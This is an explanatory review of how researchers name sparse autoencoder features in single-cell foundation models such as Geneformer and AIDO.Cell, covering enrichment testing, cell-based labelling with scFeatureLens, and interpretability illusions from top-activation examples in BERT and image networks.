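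If a researcher tests one feature against 5,000 gene sets, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.00001 to pass on its own. The overlap of four genes, with a p-value of 0.00004, would fail on its own but would pass if four other gene sets had smaller p-values, because the limit for the fifth-smallest p-value is 0.00005. Gene sets often share members, so a list that matches one cell-division set will usually match several, and each match makes it easier for the others to pass. This partly explains why annotated features have eight enrichments on average.

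The 5% limit applies to enrichments, not to features. If 5% of the 336,067 enrichments were false, that would be about 16,800, and a feature needs only one enrichment to count as annotated. A feature with a single enrichment near the limit has much weaker support than one with dozens, but both count equally toward the annotation rate.

### Letting each feature set the length of its list

A fixed cut of 20 genes can be too long for some features and too short for others. Suppose a feature is strongly active at three genes, all in the 200-gene pathway, and barely active anywhere else. Against 20,000 background genes, a list of those three has a p-value of about 0.000001. Adding 17 genes from outside the pathway raises the p-value to about 0.001, which may not be significant after the correction. If a feature is equally active at 500 genes, a list of 20 covers only 4% of them.

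*SAEs on AIDO.Cell* instead sets the length of each feature's top-gene list by the feature's participation ratio, the effective number of genes at which it is active. *Project overview* (2026), a companion post, describes this as an alternative to an arbitrary cutoff.

If a feature has the same mean activation $a$ at $m$ genes and zero at all others, the sum of squares is $ma^2$ and the sum of fourth powers is $ma^4$. Squaring the first sum and dividing by the second gives exactly $m$, so a feature that is equally active at 12 genes gets a list of 12 genes.

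Real features are less tidy, and the ratio can cut the list at an arbitrary point. For example, a feature might have a mean activation of 1 at one gene and 0.1 at each of 400 others. The sum of squares is 5 and the sum of fourth powers is 1.04, so the ratio is 5²/1.04, or about 24. A natural list for this feature would have either one gene or all 401. A list of 24 contains the main gene and 23 others with the same mean activation as the 377 it leaves out.

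The test also has little power when the list is very short. If the list is a single gene and a set of 19 genes contains it, the p-value against a background of 19,000 genes is 0.001, which will rarely remain significant after the correction. Such a feature may still be easy to interpret, because the gene's name is a good label.

### Raw neurons and independent components as baselines

*SAEs on AIDO.Cell* tested its gene lists against the Gene Ontology and found significant enrichment for 64% of the 5,120 features, compared with about 34% of the model's raw neurons at the same layer. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* reports the same two figures. Comparing the two rates is more informative than looking at either alone, because any leniency in the test should have raised both. About a third of the neurons also had significant enrichment, so enrichment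 doesn't prove that a unit represents a single concept.

The two studies used different cells, list lengths and databases, so the rates of 64% for AIDO.Cell and 52.4% for Geneformer don't show that AIDO.Cell's features are easier to name. The post doesn't state its background either. A whole-genome background is easier to defend here because AIDO.Cell takes in all of its roughly 19,000 genes for every cell, including those with no detected expression (see *Project overview*), so every gene has a position and could appear on a list.

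*SAEs on AIDO.Cell* also compared how specific the enriched terms were, using information content, which is usually defined as the negative logarithm of the share of genes that belong to a term. Out of 20,000 genes, a term with 200 members scores 4.6 and one with 4,000 scores 1.6. The post scored each feature by its highest-scoring enriched term, and the SAE's features scored higher than the raw neurons.

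But the components found by independent component analysis had nearly the same distribution of scores as the SAE's features. This older method looks for directions in the model's internal state whose values are as statistically independent as possible. The post concludes that the SAE's features are more specific than raw neurons, but not more than the units from every other way of splitting up the internal state, and that the SAE's advantages lie elsewhere, for example in sparsity. Specific labels are therefore no evidence that the SAE found the model's own units. Taking the highest score also favours units with many enriched terms, since each extra term is another chance at a high score.

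### One list, many possible names

Feature 3717 at layer 0 of Geneformer is labeled "Cell cycle (G2/M)" in the atlas but "DNA Repair" in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026). The labels may both be correct. The feature shares 113 enriched terms with a feature in the next layer, so it has at least 113 enriched terms, and both labels could be among them. However, the four top genes printed in the atlas all have roles in cell division, so "Cell cycle" summarizes those four better.

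The choice of label affects how later results are interpreted. When Kendiukhov set feature 3717 to zero, activity fell in a layer-6 feature labelled "Kinetochore", after the structure that attaches chromosomes to the machinery that separates them. Using the label "DNA Repair" for feature 3717, Kendiukhov interpreted this as the model's version of a known mechanism by which DNA damage halts cell division. Under the atlas's label, the result would be one cell-division feature affecting another, which is much less surprising.

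Kendiukhov calls feature 146 at the same layer "Nervous System Development". The feature shares 142 terms with one of the features it affects, and a label chosen from more than a hundred candidates gives a reader little information about the others. Twenty genes can match so many sets because a gene assigned to a narrow Gene Ontology term also belongs to the broader terms above it in the hierarchy, and because the pathway databases cover much of the same biology.

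Researchers could pick the most significant term, the most specific one, or the one that covers the most genes on the list, and these will often differ. A fixed rule prevents researchers from choosing the term that best fits their preferred interpretation. Publishing the gene list with the label is better still, because readers can then judge the alternatives. Grouping terms that match the same few genes would also help, so that 113 terms do not look like 113 separate findings.

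### Broad terms and the wrong background

Some labels are general enough to fit thousands of genes. Among the layer-5 features with the most effects on later layers, Kendiukhov lists "Organelle Organization", "Protein Modification" and "Negative Regulation of Gene Expression". A random list will also contain many of a broad term's genes, and the test accounts for this, so breadth alone does not make a term easy to match. Broad terms become easy to match when the background includes genes that the cells do not express.

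Suppose a broad term includes 4,000 of 20,000 genes, all of them among the 8,000 that a certain kind of cell expresses. A random list of 20 expressed genes would contain about 10 of the term's genes, and it would contain 13 or more about 13% of the time, so an overlap of 13 has a p-value of 0.13 when tested against the expressed genes. Tested against all 20,000 genes, the same overlap has a p-value of 0.000015. Using all 20,000 genes as the background could therefore give many features a broad label only because their top genes are active in the cell.

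Information content helps identify broad labels after the test. A researcher could also set a maximum size for gene sets before the test, but any maximum would be arbitrary, and some features may really be broad.

### What the databases leave out

An enrichment test can find only functions that have already been catalogued. *Project overview* acknowledges that the Gene Ontology favours well-characterised pathways. A poorly studied gene belongs to few sets, so it usually counts as a miss even if it works alongside the other genes on the list, while a heavily studied gene belongs to many and can contribute to enrichments that have little to do with the feature. Kendiukhov compares this to study bias in maps of protein interactions, where well-known genes appear to have more partners because researchers have studied them more. In that paper, 8 of the 20 features with the most effects on later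 layers had no annotation.

A feature may lack an annotation even when the databases cover its genes. For the atlas, Kendiukhov grouped features without annotations by how many of their top 20 genes they shared. Only 2–3% formed groups of their own, and some of those groups consisted of genes for ribosomal proteins, which are part of the cell's protein-making machinery. KEGG and Reactome both have gene sets for the ribosome, so a list made up mostly of these genes should have easily passed the annotation test. Either the lists had fewer ribosomal genes than the description suggests, or the test missed some obvious cases.

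The databases also have no gene sets for technical effects, such as sequencing depth or cell damage. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* found both technical and biological signals in the features of scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer. Enrichment will leave a technical feature unlabeled or, if the affected genes happen to share a function, wrongly give it a biological label.

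### Genes below the cut

Fisher's test counts the twenty genes on the list equally, even if the first has a mean activation ten times higher than the twentieth, and ignores all the others. If several genes near the cutoff have nearly equal means, a slightly different sample of cells could change the list and possibly the label.

One option is to repeat the test with lists of 10, 20 and 50 genes and keep only the labels that recur. Another is to use a test that covers the entire ranking, such as the original gene set enrichment analysis. That method suits rankings in which every gene has a different value, but a sparse feature may have a mean activation of zero at thousands of genes, which makes their order arbitrary.

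Neither response changes what the ranking measures. *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models* (Claye, Marschall and colleagues, 2025) instead selects genes by whether changing their expression alters the feature's activation. These can differ from the genes where the feature is most active.

### Asking a language model for the name

Researchers can also give a gene list to a language model and ask what the genes have in common. The documentation for DRVI, a program that breaks single-cell data into separate factors, lists this as an option for factors that remain unnamed after enrichment tests. It describes using either a single prompt, which the user can inspect, or CASSIA, a system in which several language-model agents propose a label, check it and attach a quality score.

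A language model can draw on knowledge that no gene set contains, and it can summarize twenty overlapping terms in one phrase. But it has no equivalent of the p-value, which allows an enrichment test to end without a significant result. It can write a plausible description of almost any list of genes, including a random one. Models are also trained on far more text about some genes than others, so this method still favors well-studied genes.

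Two error rates would show how far to trust such names. The first is how often the model confidently names a set of random genes. These should be drawn from the genes that the cells express, which tend to share some general functions and so are harder to recognise as random. The second is how often the model misnames a known gene set when the prompt withholds its title. This test is too easy because the model's training data probably includes descriptions of known sets, so a low error rate on Gene Ontology terms would not guarantee a low one on the mixed lists that SAE features produce.

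### A B-cell label in cells that are not B cells

Feature 1116 at layer 0 of Geneformer is labeled "B cell activation". B cells are white blood cells that produce antibodies. The SAE learned its features from K562 cells, which come from a different branch of blood-cell development. Kendiukhov also ranked the feature's genes in K562 cells, so no B cell data contributed to the label.

The atlas paper lists three of the feature's 20 top genes: *ARL6IP4*, *SQSTM1* and *JAK1*. *ARL6IP4* has a role in processing RNA, *SQSTM1* helps cells dispose of damaged proteins, and *JAK1* passes on signals from receptors on the cell surface. Many kinds of cell use all three genes, and none is a B cell marker.

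The label could still be statistically sound. The feature has significant enrichments in the Gene Ontology, KEGG and Reactome, and a smaller background would not necessarily remove them. Suppose K562 cells express 8,000 genes, including 40 of the 200 in a B-cell gene set. An overlap of 4 out of 20 would then have a p-value of about 0.000002, compared with 0.00004 against the whole genome.

A gene that only B cells express cannot appear in a list made from K562 cells, so any overlap with a B-cell gene set must come from genes that other cells also use, such as those for general signalling. The more clearly a gene marks B cells, the less likely it is to have contributed to this label.

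The list therefore supports the claim that, in K562 cells, some of the genes with the feature's highest average activations also take part in B cell activation. It doesn't show that the feature detects B cells or that K562 cells are doing anything B cells do. "Signalling genes" might be a better label, but three genes out of 20 are too few to decide.

Other labels have the same problem. "Nervous System Development" and "Herpes simplex infection" (feature 1057 at layer 5) also come from K562 cells. A gene set for a viral infection includes many human genes that have other functions in healthy cells. One scGPT feature is labelled "Heart Development", although its SAE was trained on immune, kidney and lung cells. One AIDO.Cell feature is labelled "Germinal center formation". Germinal centres are sites in lymph nodes and similar tissues where B cells multiply, but the SAE was trained on circulating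 blood. That sample did contain B cells, so a link to B cells is more plausible for this feature than for feature 1116.

Geneformer itself was trained on many cell types, so it may have a direction for B cells, and feature 1116 may capture it. Kendiukhov also ran the Tabula Sapiens cells, which include B cells, through Geneformer and the K562-trained SAEs. If feature 1116 is much more active in B cells than in other immune cells, that would support the label in a way the gene list cannot. If it is as active in kidney cells as in B cells, the label should be dropped.

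## Naming a feature from the cells in its top percentile

A second way to name features, the cell route, starts by ranking cells instead of genes, because a list of genes cannot show whether a feature such as 1116 is more active in B cells. The researcher takes one group of cells in which the feature is highly active and another in which it is inactive, finds genes whose expression differs between the groups, and runs an enrichment test on those genes. The feature need not be active at any of them, since they only have to distinguish the two groups.

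Schuster automated this method in a program called scFeatureLens and applied it to two models' representations of the same human bone marrow cells. One model was Geneformer. The other, multiDGD, represents each cell by 20 numbers and has a decoder, a network that predicts every gene's expression level from those numbers. Each model's SAE had 10,000 features and took one vector per cell as input.

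### How scFeatureLens works

For each active feature, the program does the following:

1. Form a high group from the cells at the 99th percentile of the feature's activations.
2. Form a low group by sampling up to 1,000 cells in which the activation is zero.
3. Compare the groups' predicted expression of each gene with a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. Correct the p-values for the number of genes, and calculate the fold change, the ratio of the two averages.
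4. Keep genes with a corrected p-value below 0.00001 and an average that is at least twice as high, or less than half as high, in the high group. If no gene qualifies, raise the p-value limit to 0.05 and ignore the fold change.
5. Test the remaining genes against every Gene Ontology term that has 20 to 500 members among the 13,431 genes in the data. Record the terms with a p-value below 0.01.

One of the tests in the last step is binomial. If $s$ genes remain and a term covers a share $q$ of all the genes, the probability of at least $k$ matches by chance is

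$$p=\sum_{i=k}^{s}\binom{s}{i}q^i(1-q)^{s-i}.$$

A term with 100 members covers 0.74% of the 13,431 genes. A list of 300 genes would contain about two of the term's members by chance, and must contain seven for the p-value to fall below 0.01. The program also runs a Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all genes by fold change and checks whether a term's members rank unusually high or low. Schuster doesn't specify which of the two p-values must be below 0.01.

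The fourth step has two weaknesses. First, it applies its loosest limits to the features with the weakest contrasts. If one gene passes the strict limits, the list has one gene, but if none passes, the looser limits could let in thousands. Second, it puts genes that are higher in the high group and genes that are lower into the same list. Suppose a feature is active in the precursors of red blood cells, and most of the low group are immune cells. The program could label the feature "immune response" because immune genes are much lower in the high group. Testing the two sets of genes separately would prevent this.

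### Dozens of terms are not a name

| | multiDGD | Geneformer |
|---|---|---|
| Active features | 5,318 | 7,073 |
| Features with at least one term | 4,374 (82%) | 5,290 (75%) |
| Average number of terms per feature | 95.5 | 48.7 |
| Most terms for one feature | 482 | 254 |

Annotated features in Kendiukhov's Geneformer atlas had about eight enrichments each. One reason for the difference is that scFeatureLens applies its 0.01 cutoff to each term's p-value without correcting for the number of terms. Schuster found 2,596 different terms across the two models, so the program must have tested at least that many for each feature. If the p-values were accurate, about 26 terms would pass by chance for a feature unrelated to any of them, which is more than half of the Geneformer average. The true number is probably lower for features with short gene lists, because a binomial test on a short list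 often cannot produce a p-value just under the cutoff. Indeed, 944 of the active multiDGD features had no terms.

Many of the terms also don't distinguish one feature from another, so a feature can have 95 of them and still lack a name. In multiDGD, the most common term appeared in more than 2,500 features, over half of those annotated. The five most common terms included "immune response", "inflammatory response" and "cell surface receptor signaling pathway" for multiDGD, and "translation" and "chromatin binding" for Geneformer.

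Favouring terms that few features share can shorten the description. Text search engines similarly give common words little weight. A term attached to 2,500 of 4,374 features would get a weight of $\ln(4{,}374/2{,}500)$, or 0.56, while one attached to ten features would get 6.08. Claye and colleagues used a simpler rule in their enrichment analysis and kept only the pathway with the highest enrichment score. This gives every annotated feature a single name but hides close runners-up.

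Schuster mainly used the terms to map the features and search them by topic, and long lists are less of a problem for those uses. A search for "stem cell" can find useful features even if each also has 90 other terms. But the lists are little help in judging whether two models have learned the same features. The Geneformer features covered all 2,499 terms found for multiDGD, but when Schuster paired the two models' features to match their terms as closely as possible, the average similarity was only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

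### How many cells are in each group

The number of cells in the high group depends on whether the percentile is calculated over all cells or only over those in which the feature is active. The bone marrow data has 69,249 cells, and an average cell activates 186 of multiDGD's 5,318 active features, so an average feature is active in about 2,400 cells. The top 1% of all cells would be 692 cells, more than a quarter of those in which the feature is active. The top 1% of cells with non-zero activation would be 24 cells. Schuster defines the high group by "the 99th percentile of the feature activations", which could mean either.

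Schuster also analysed a few features by hand, using cells at the 95th percentile as the high group and cells at the 5th percentile as the low group. The described method excludes zeros when comparing cells within one cell type. For feature 1238, the high group had 35 cells and the low group had 3,483. The top and bottom 5% of the same cells should be about equal in size, so the low group probably included the cells with zero activation. If so, the analysis compared very active cells with inactive ones rather than weakly active ones.

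A group of 35 cells can be enough to detect a large difference, but a few unusual cells can change the group's average, and many of the cells may come from the same donor. Claye and colleagues classed features active in fewer than 100 cells as having too little data, because they did not expect a biological signal in such a small part of their data sets. A minimum like this could exclude a feature for a rare cell type. Repeating the comparison on random halves of the high group would show whether the resulting genes depend on a few cells, without excluding any feature in advance.

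### When the genes only mark the cell type

The low group is sampled from all cells in which the feature is inactive, so it usually contains a different mix of cell types from the high group. Suppose a feature responds to interferon (a signal that cells release during infections) only in B cells. The high group then consists entirely of B cells, whereas the low group might be 5% B cells.

| Average expression | High group | Low group, all types | Fold change | Low group, B cells only | Fold change |
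|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cell marker | 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Interferon-response gene | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When the low group includes all cell types, the B-cell marker has a much larger fold change than the interferon gene, even though it does not distinguish these B cells from other B cells. Real B cells have many such markers, so the label would probably describe B cells in general. Restricting both groups to B cells removes the marker and leaves the interferon gene.

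Schuster called a feature local if its average activation was significantly higher in one cell type than in all the others, and global otherwise. Of the active features, 908 of multiDGD's were local, compared with 409 of Geneformer's. For a local feature, comparing high cells with zero cells is close to comparing one cell type with the rest of the bone marrow. Global features can have the same problem. A feature active only in two kinds of B cell would count as global, but its high group would still consist of B cells.

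The simplest check is to list the cell types in the high group. Claye and colleagues did this for every cell that activated a feature, using the cell type, tissue and patient recorded with each cell. They called a feature tissue-specific if at least 70% of its active cells came from one tissue, and they found that a large proportion of features were specific to a cell type. Such a share has to be compared with the share in the whole dataset, since 70% from blood means little if 70% of all the cells are blood cells.

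Their method for finding the genes behind a feature by changing a cell's expression also reduces the problem. It pairs each cell in which the feature is highly active with the cells that have the most similar representations in the model but in which the feature is inactive. Cells with similar representations will often be of the same type, even if they are unlabelled. Schuster's program could use the same pairing to choose its low group.

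### Three features compared within B cells

Schuster applied the manual comparison to three local features, each within the kind of B cell where it was most active.

| Feature | Cells compared | Enriched terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | Transitional B cells, which are not yet mature | Response to interferon beta |
| 1238 | Naive CD20+ B cells, which have not yet met their target | Citrullination of histone H3 at one site |
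| 5205 | B1 B cells, an innate-like kind | Binding to toll-like receptor 4, haptoglobin and the RAGE receptor |

None of these labels is simply "B cell", so the restriction did what it was meant to do. Feature 1500 is the easiest to interpret, because interferon beta affects how transitional B cells develop. However, all three features were chosen because they are more active in one kind of B cell than elsewhere, and a comparison within that kind can only explain why a feature is more active in some of those cells than in others. If feature 1500 mainly identifies transitional B cells, "response to interferon beta" describes a secondary variation in its activation. Running the comparison both with and without the restriction would give a fuller label, such as "transitional B cells, especially those responding to interferon".

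The label for feature 1238 refers to a chemical change in histones, the proteins around which DNA is wound. Schuster interprets it as a sign of cell ageing and supports this with separate data on chromatin, the combination of DNA and histones. Chromatin tends to be more closed in ageing cells, and average openness was 24% lower in the high group. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the Gene Ontology, but it has some weaknesses:

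- The average covered 129,921 columns, which is exactly the number of chromatin regions plus the number of genes in the data. It may therefore have mixed gene expression with openness.
- The standard errors imply that openness varied about six times as much among the 35 high cells as among the low cells, so a few cells could account for much of the difference.
- Low openness can also mean that the experiment captured less material from a cell.

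The automated program could not have produced this label. Only a small family of enzymes carries out citrullination, so the term has far fewer than the 20 genes required.

Schuster reads feature 5205 as a sign of increased immune activity and possibly of an ability to kill other cells, but the feature could instead be detecting B cells contaminated with RNA from other cells. Haptoglobin is a blood protein that binds haemoglobin, and the Gene Ontology's term for haptoglobin binding consists largely of haemoglobin genes, which B cells do not normally express. The terms for the two receptors include *S100A8* and *S100A9*, which monocytes and neutrophils express strongly. Bone marrow is full of red-cell precursors, monocytes and neutrophils, and RNA from broken cells often contaminates other cells in a sample. The list of genes behind the terms would help to show whether these genes produced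 the enrichment.

### Testing expression that a model has predicted

scFeatureLens compares the expression that multiDGD predicts, not the expression that sequencing measured. Both the feature's activation and the predictions come from the same 20 numbers, so the two are almost bound to be related.

A simplified decoder shows why. Let $\mathbf{z}_c$ be the 20 numbers for cell $c$, and suppose the decoder predicts the expression of gene $g$ as $\mathbf{w}_g\cdot\mathbf{z}_c$, where $\mathbf{w}_g$ is a list of 20 weights. The average difference between the two groups is then

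$$\mathbf{w}_g\cdot(\bar{\mathbf{z}}_{\text{high}}-\bar{\mathbf{z}}_{\text{low}}).$$

This is zero only if the gene's weights are perpendicular to the difference between the groups' average positions, which is rare. Choosing cells by their activation guarantees that the groups differ in position, so almost every gene will differ at least slightly. The predictions also lack the random noise of real measurements, so even small differences look highly significant. multiDGD's decoder isn't linear, but the same argument applies. Even a random direction in the 20-dimensional space could produce a long list of genes, so running the program on random directions would give a baseline for the 82% annotation rate.

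The predictions also affect the enrichment test. The binomial formula treats each gene on the list as an independent draw, but all 13,431 predictions are made from the same 20 numbers, so large groups of them must rise and fall together. If one gene in a related group passes the threshold, others probably will too, and their shared term will get a p-value that is too small.

In *False signals induced by single-cell imputation*, Andrews and Hemberg (2019) measured the effects of a similar problem in six programs that fill in or smooth noisy expression data, including an autoencoder called DCA. In simulated data, DCA produced correlations above 0.75 between genes that had been generated independently. All six programs also made marker genes less reproducible between two sequencing methods applied to the same tissues. Requiring a large difference in expression reduced the false results but did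 not eliminate them. scFeatureLens starts with such a requirement but drops it for features where no gene meets the strict limits.

Smoothing can also hide differences. *Demystifying “drop-outs” in single-cell UMI data* used DCA to process two similar kinds of T cell, either together or separately. A test for differences between the two kinds found 156 genes after joint processing and 320 after separate processing. Processing the groups separately can itself create differences between them, so the larger number is not necessarily closer to the truth. Neither study tested multiDGD, so the size of these effects in Schuster's results is unknown.

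Using predicted expression is still reasonable, because a researcher who wants to know what a feature represents in the model may care more about the model's prediction for a cell than about the noisy measurement. The label then describes the decoder as well as the cell. Repeating the test on measured counts would help separate the two, because a gene that differs only in the predictions is weak evidence about the cells.

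The argument is harder to make for Geneformer, which doesn't output counts. Schuster doesn't explain where the predicted counts for Geneformer's features came from. If they came from multiDGD, the labels for these features partly describe a different model.

### Donors, laboratories and sequencing methods

High and low cells can also differ in where they came from and how a laboratory processed them. For example, if most of the high group came from male donors, genes on the Y chromosome would appear on the list whatever the feature represented.

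The October 2025 preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* found features that captured technical signals, and many that captured cell types across several studies but often did not unify a type into a single general representation. The cell-type finding applies only to scGPT and scFoundation, the two models the preprint covered. The 2026 workshop version adds Geneformer, but its abstract omits that finding.

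A model might have one feature for monocytes from one study and another for monocytes from a second. Naming features from their top cells would label both "monocyte", though each label would be wrong for the monocytes from the other study. The cells with low activation of the first feature would also include monocytes from the second study, so comparing them with the top cells would mix the biology of monocytes with differences between laboratories. Schuster's analysis could not have revealed this problem because it used a single bone marrow data set. multiDGD is designed to separate technical differences from biological ones, which should reduce the problem, but Geneformer has no equivalent.

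*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) measured the technical information in features computed for pairs of genes by testing how well classifiers could identify the donor or the sequencing method from them. The features come from research on the same kind of model, but they are not SAE features. The paper scored the classifiers by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

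| What the classifier had to identify | AUC |
|---|---|
| Donor, immune cells (21 donors) | 0.85–0.87 |
| Donor, lung cells (4 donors) | 0.94–0.96 |
| Sequencing method | 0.96–0.99 |

Donors were easier to identify in the lung data than in the immune cell data, yet the lung results were more stable. When the analysis gave each donor equal weight, the new scores for the gene pairs correlated with the old ones at 0.997 in lung and 0.929 in immune cells, where 17% of the scores changed sign. The lung data already had a good balance of donors. Technical information in the data therefore doesn't mean a result is distorted, and balance between donors matters more. For the cell route, this suggests drawing the high and low groups from the same donors and sequencing methods in the same proportions.

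### What each route reveals about the same feature

No feature has a label from both studies, because Kendiukhov and Schuster trained different SAEs on different versions of Geneformer. Their annotation rates of 52.4% and 75% come from different cells and tests, so comparing them doesn't establish which route works better. But a researcher could apply both routes to any SAE that gives an activation for each gene in each cell. For the cell route, they would first need to compute a single activation per cell, such as the average over its genes.

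Three made-up features show how the results could differ.

| Where the feature is active | Gene route | Cell route |
|---|---|---|
| At ribosomal genes in every cell | Ribosomal genes | Little contrast, or cells in which sequencing detected more ribosomal genes |
| At every gene in B cells | Genes that occur mainly in B cells | B cells and their marker genes |
| At housekeeping genes, but only in dividing cells | Housekeeping genes | Dividing cells and cell-division genes |

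Naming from genes works better for the first feature, which hardly varies between cells. For the second, both methods point to B cells, but only naming from cells shows that the feature responds to the whole cell rather than to particular genes. The third feature gets two unrelated labels, "housekeeping" and "cell division". Each describes one of the conditions under which the feature is active, and a good label would include both.

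If a feature is active in cells that have stopped expressing a gene, the cell route can also find that gene, because its expression is lower in the high group. The gene route cannot rank the gene because a missing gene has no position. The cell route works here only if the analysis records the direction of the difference, which scFeatureLens's combined gene list does not.

Naming a feature from its top cells depends on having varied cells. Ranking K562 cells could connect feature 1116 to a stage of cell division or to stress, but never to B cells. If B cells filled the top percentile of the Tabula Sapiens cells, a second comparison among B cells alone could test whether "activation" belongs in the label.

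## What weaker activations and other datasets reveal

A ranking can only include inputs from the dataset that produced it, which is why B cells could overturn the label of feature 1116. The top few entries also cover only a small part of a feature's activity. A researcher who reads further down the list or ranks a different dataset may find a different pattern and choose a different label.

### Why the top of a ranking can mislead

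Suppose a feature is active at 1,000 positions. At 20 of them the gene has a role in cell division and the activation is 10. At the other 980 the gene has a role in protein synthesis and the activation is 4. The top 20 positions all involve cell division, although they make up 2% of the feature's active positions and about 5% of its total activation.

*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) describes a real unit of this kind. In the paper's SAEs for language models, each feature combines two intermediate units and can be active only when both are. One intermediate unit responded to the suffix "-like", to words for regions and directions, and to spiritual ideas. The geographical words came mainly from the middle half of the unit's activations and the other two groups from other parts of the range, so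 a label based only on its strongest examples would have been incomplete. The finished features built from this unit separated the three groups. The example shows that one unit can respond to different concepts at different strengths. But Kurochkin and colleagues expected intermediate units to mix concepts, because there are far fewer of them than features, so the example doesn't show how often finished features do this.

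The top few examples can also share a property by accident. Suppose half of a feature's active inputs have some irrelevant property. If the inputs are independent, the chance that the top five all have it is $(1/2)^5$, or 3%. But a person looking for a pattern considers many properties. With 100 independent properties of this kind, the chance that the top five share at least one is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{32}\right)^{100}\approx 0.96.$$

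With the top 20 inputs, the same calculation gives about 0.01%. In practice, longer lists give less protection than this, because several top inputs may come from the same document or donor.

For some features, even the order of the top examples is arbitrary. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) report 62 features for a Llama language model that fire almost exclusively at the marker that opens each text. Llama reads from left to right, so its internal state at that marker is the same whatever text follows. These features should therefore have the same activation at the start of every text. The "top" texts are then just the ones the software lists first, and a label based on their content would be meaningless.

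### Neuron 221 in BERT

The best-known warning about top examples predates the use of SAEs on language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model from Google whose final layer gives each sentence a vector of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron. For each neuron, they ranked the sentences within each of four datasets and read the top ten.

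The top sentences for neuron 221 had a clear pattern in each dataset, but the pattern kept changing.

| Dataset | Sentences | What the published examples have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering test | 58,645 | They start with a date and report an event |
| Online novels | 198,085 | A character takes out an object |

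The fourth dataset was a random sample of 203,736 sentences from Wikipedia. The model was the same for every dataset, so the differences came only from the sentences.

To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set was random or came from the top of a ranking. Some of the rankings used random directions in the 768-dimensional space instead of neurons.

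| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron's ranking | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top of a random direction's ranking | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

In the most important comparison, the top sentences for random directions shared a pattern as often as those for neurons did. A random direction would not be expected to represent a concept, so a clear pattern in the top ten is weak evidence that a neuron represents anything in particular. People also find patterns readily, since at least one annotator found one in about half of the sets of random sentences.

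Across the four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe the sample as 25 neurons, but the totals for the separate datasets also add up to 25. They may have annotated 25 sets of sentences from fewer neurons, which would make the average less certain.

### Why the patterns changed

Two of the three causes that Bolukbasi and colleagues propose are annotator error and the narrow part of the language that each dataset covers. A simple classifier could identify which dataset most sentences came from using their BERT vectors, so the four datasets occupy different regions of the space. The sentences that score highest along a given direction therefore come from a different region in each dataset.

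The remaining cause, which explains why there is a pattern at all, is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. Questions about songs therefore form a cluster, and if that cluster lies further along a neuron's direction than the other Quora questions, it fills the top ten. This can happen even if the neuron doesn't respond to songs in general, because some cluster must lie furthest out in any direction, including a random one.

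They also tested whether relationships between neurons and words held across datasets, by looking for pairs in which the word became steadily more common, or steadily rarer, as the neuron's activation increased. In the novels, 27.0% of pairs behaved this way, compared with 22.7% in the question-answering passages. Only 5.9% did so in the same direction in both, while about 3.1% would be expected if the two datasets were unrelated. Some relationships therefore carried over, but most of those found in one dataset were absent from the other.

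Oikarinen and colleagues later replied that looking only at the top inputs is a cause of the illusion. The top ten Quora questions are 0.006% of that dataset, and a neuron has an activation value for all the others too. A 2021 result from Bolukbasi and colleagues supports this reply. When they compared a neuron's top ten activations in two datasets, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all of the top ten sentences from one dataset had lower activations than any of the top ten from the other, so some of the changes in pattern between datasets may be due to differences in activation strength.

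But a longer list can only partly solve the problem. The Quora dataset contains no sentences from novels, so reading all 164,246 questions would not show how neuron 221 responds to fiction. Combining the datasets into one ranking could also hide patterns, because the dataset with the highest activations could fill the whole top ten. A researcher needs a separate ranking for each kind of input, and needs to look at weaker activations as well as the top examples in each.

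BERT's neurons are easier to misname from their top activations than SAE features are, because a sparse feature's top examples cover a larger share of its activity. But a sparse feature's name can still depend on the dataset those examples come from.

### The same neuron labelled with two sets of images

The dataset researchers use to label a network is often called the probe dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how it affects the labels given to a scene-recognition network. They ran Network Dissection, which names a unit after the concept that best overlaps its top activations, with two sets of labelled images, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). Both belong to the collection that the method's inventors used.

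Of the 123 labelled neurons, 60 received very different names from the two sets. The table lists five neurons, with the overlap scores in brackets.

| Neuron | Name from ADE20k | Name from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 181 | Plant (0.068) | Potted plant (0.140) |
| 435 | Runway (0.071) | Airplane (0.189) |
| 239 | Pool table (0.069) | Horse (0.171) |
| 257 | Tent (0.042) | Bus (0.279) |
| 446 | Pool table (0.193) | TV (0.086) |

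Ramaswamy and colleagues count the first two as similar and the other three as different. All ten scores are above the method's threshold of 0.04, so a researcher with only one set of images would have had no reason to doubt any of these names.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether neurons with different labels from ADE20k and Pascal, such as neuron 239 (pool table and horse), respond to both concepts. When they scored these neurons for the concept from the other dataset, the result was usually below 0.04. They suspect that the labels differ because the datasets have different content. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. A rare concept covers little area, which limits its possible overlap score. The cut-off for a top activation also changes, because the method calculates it from the probe dataset.

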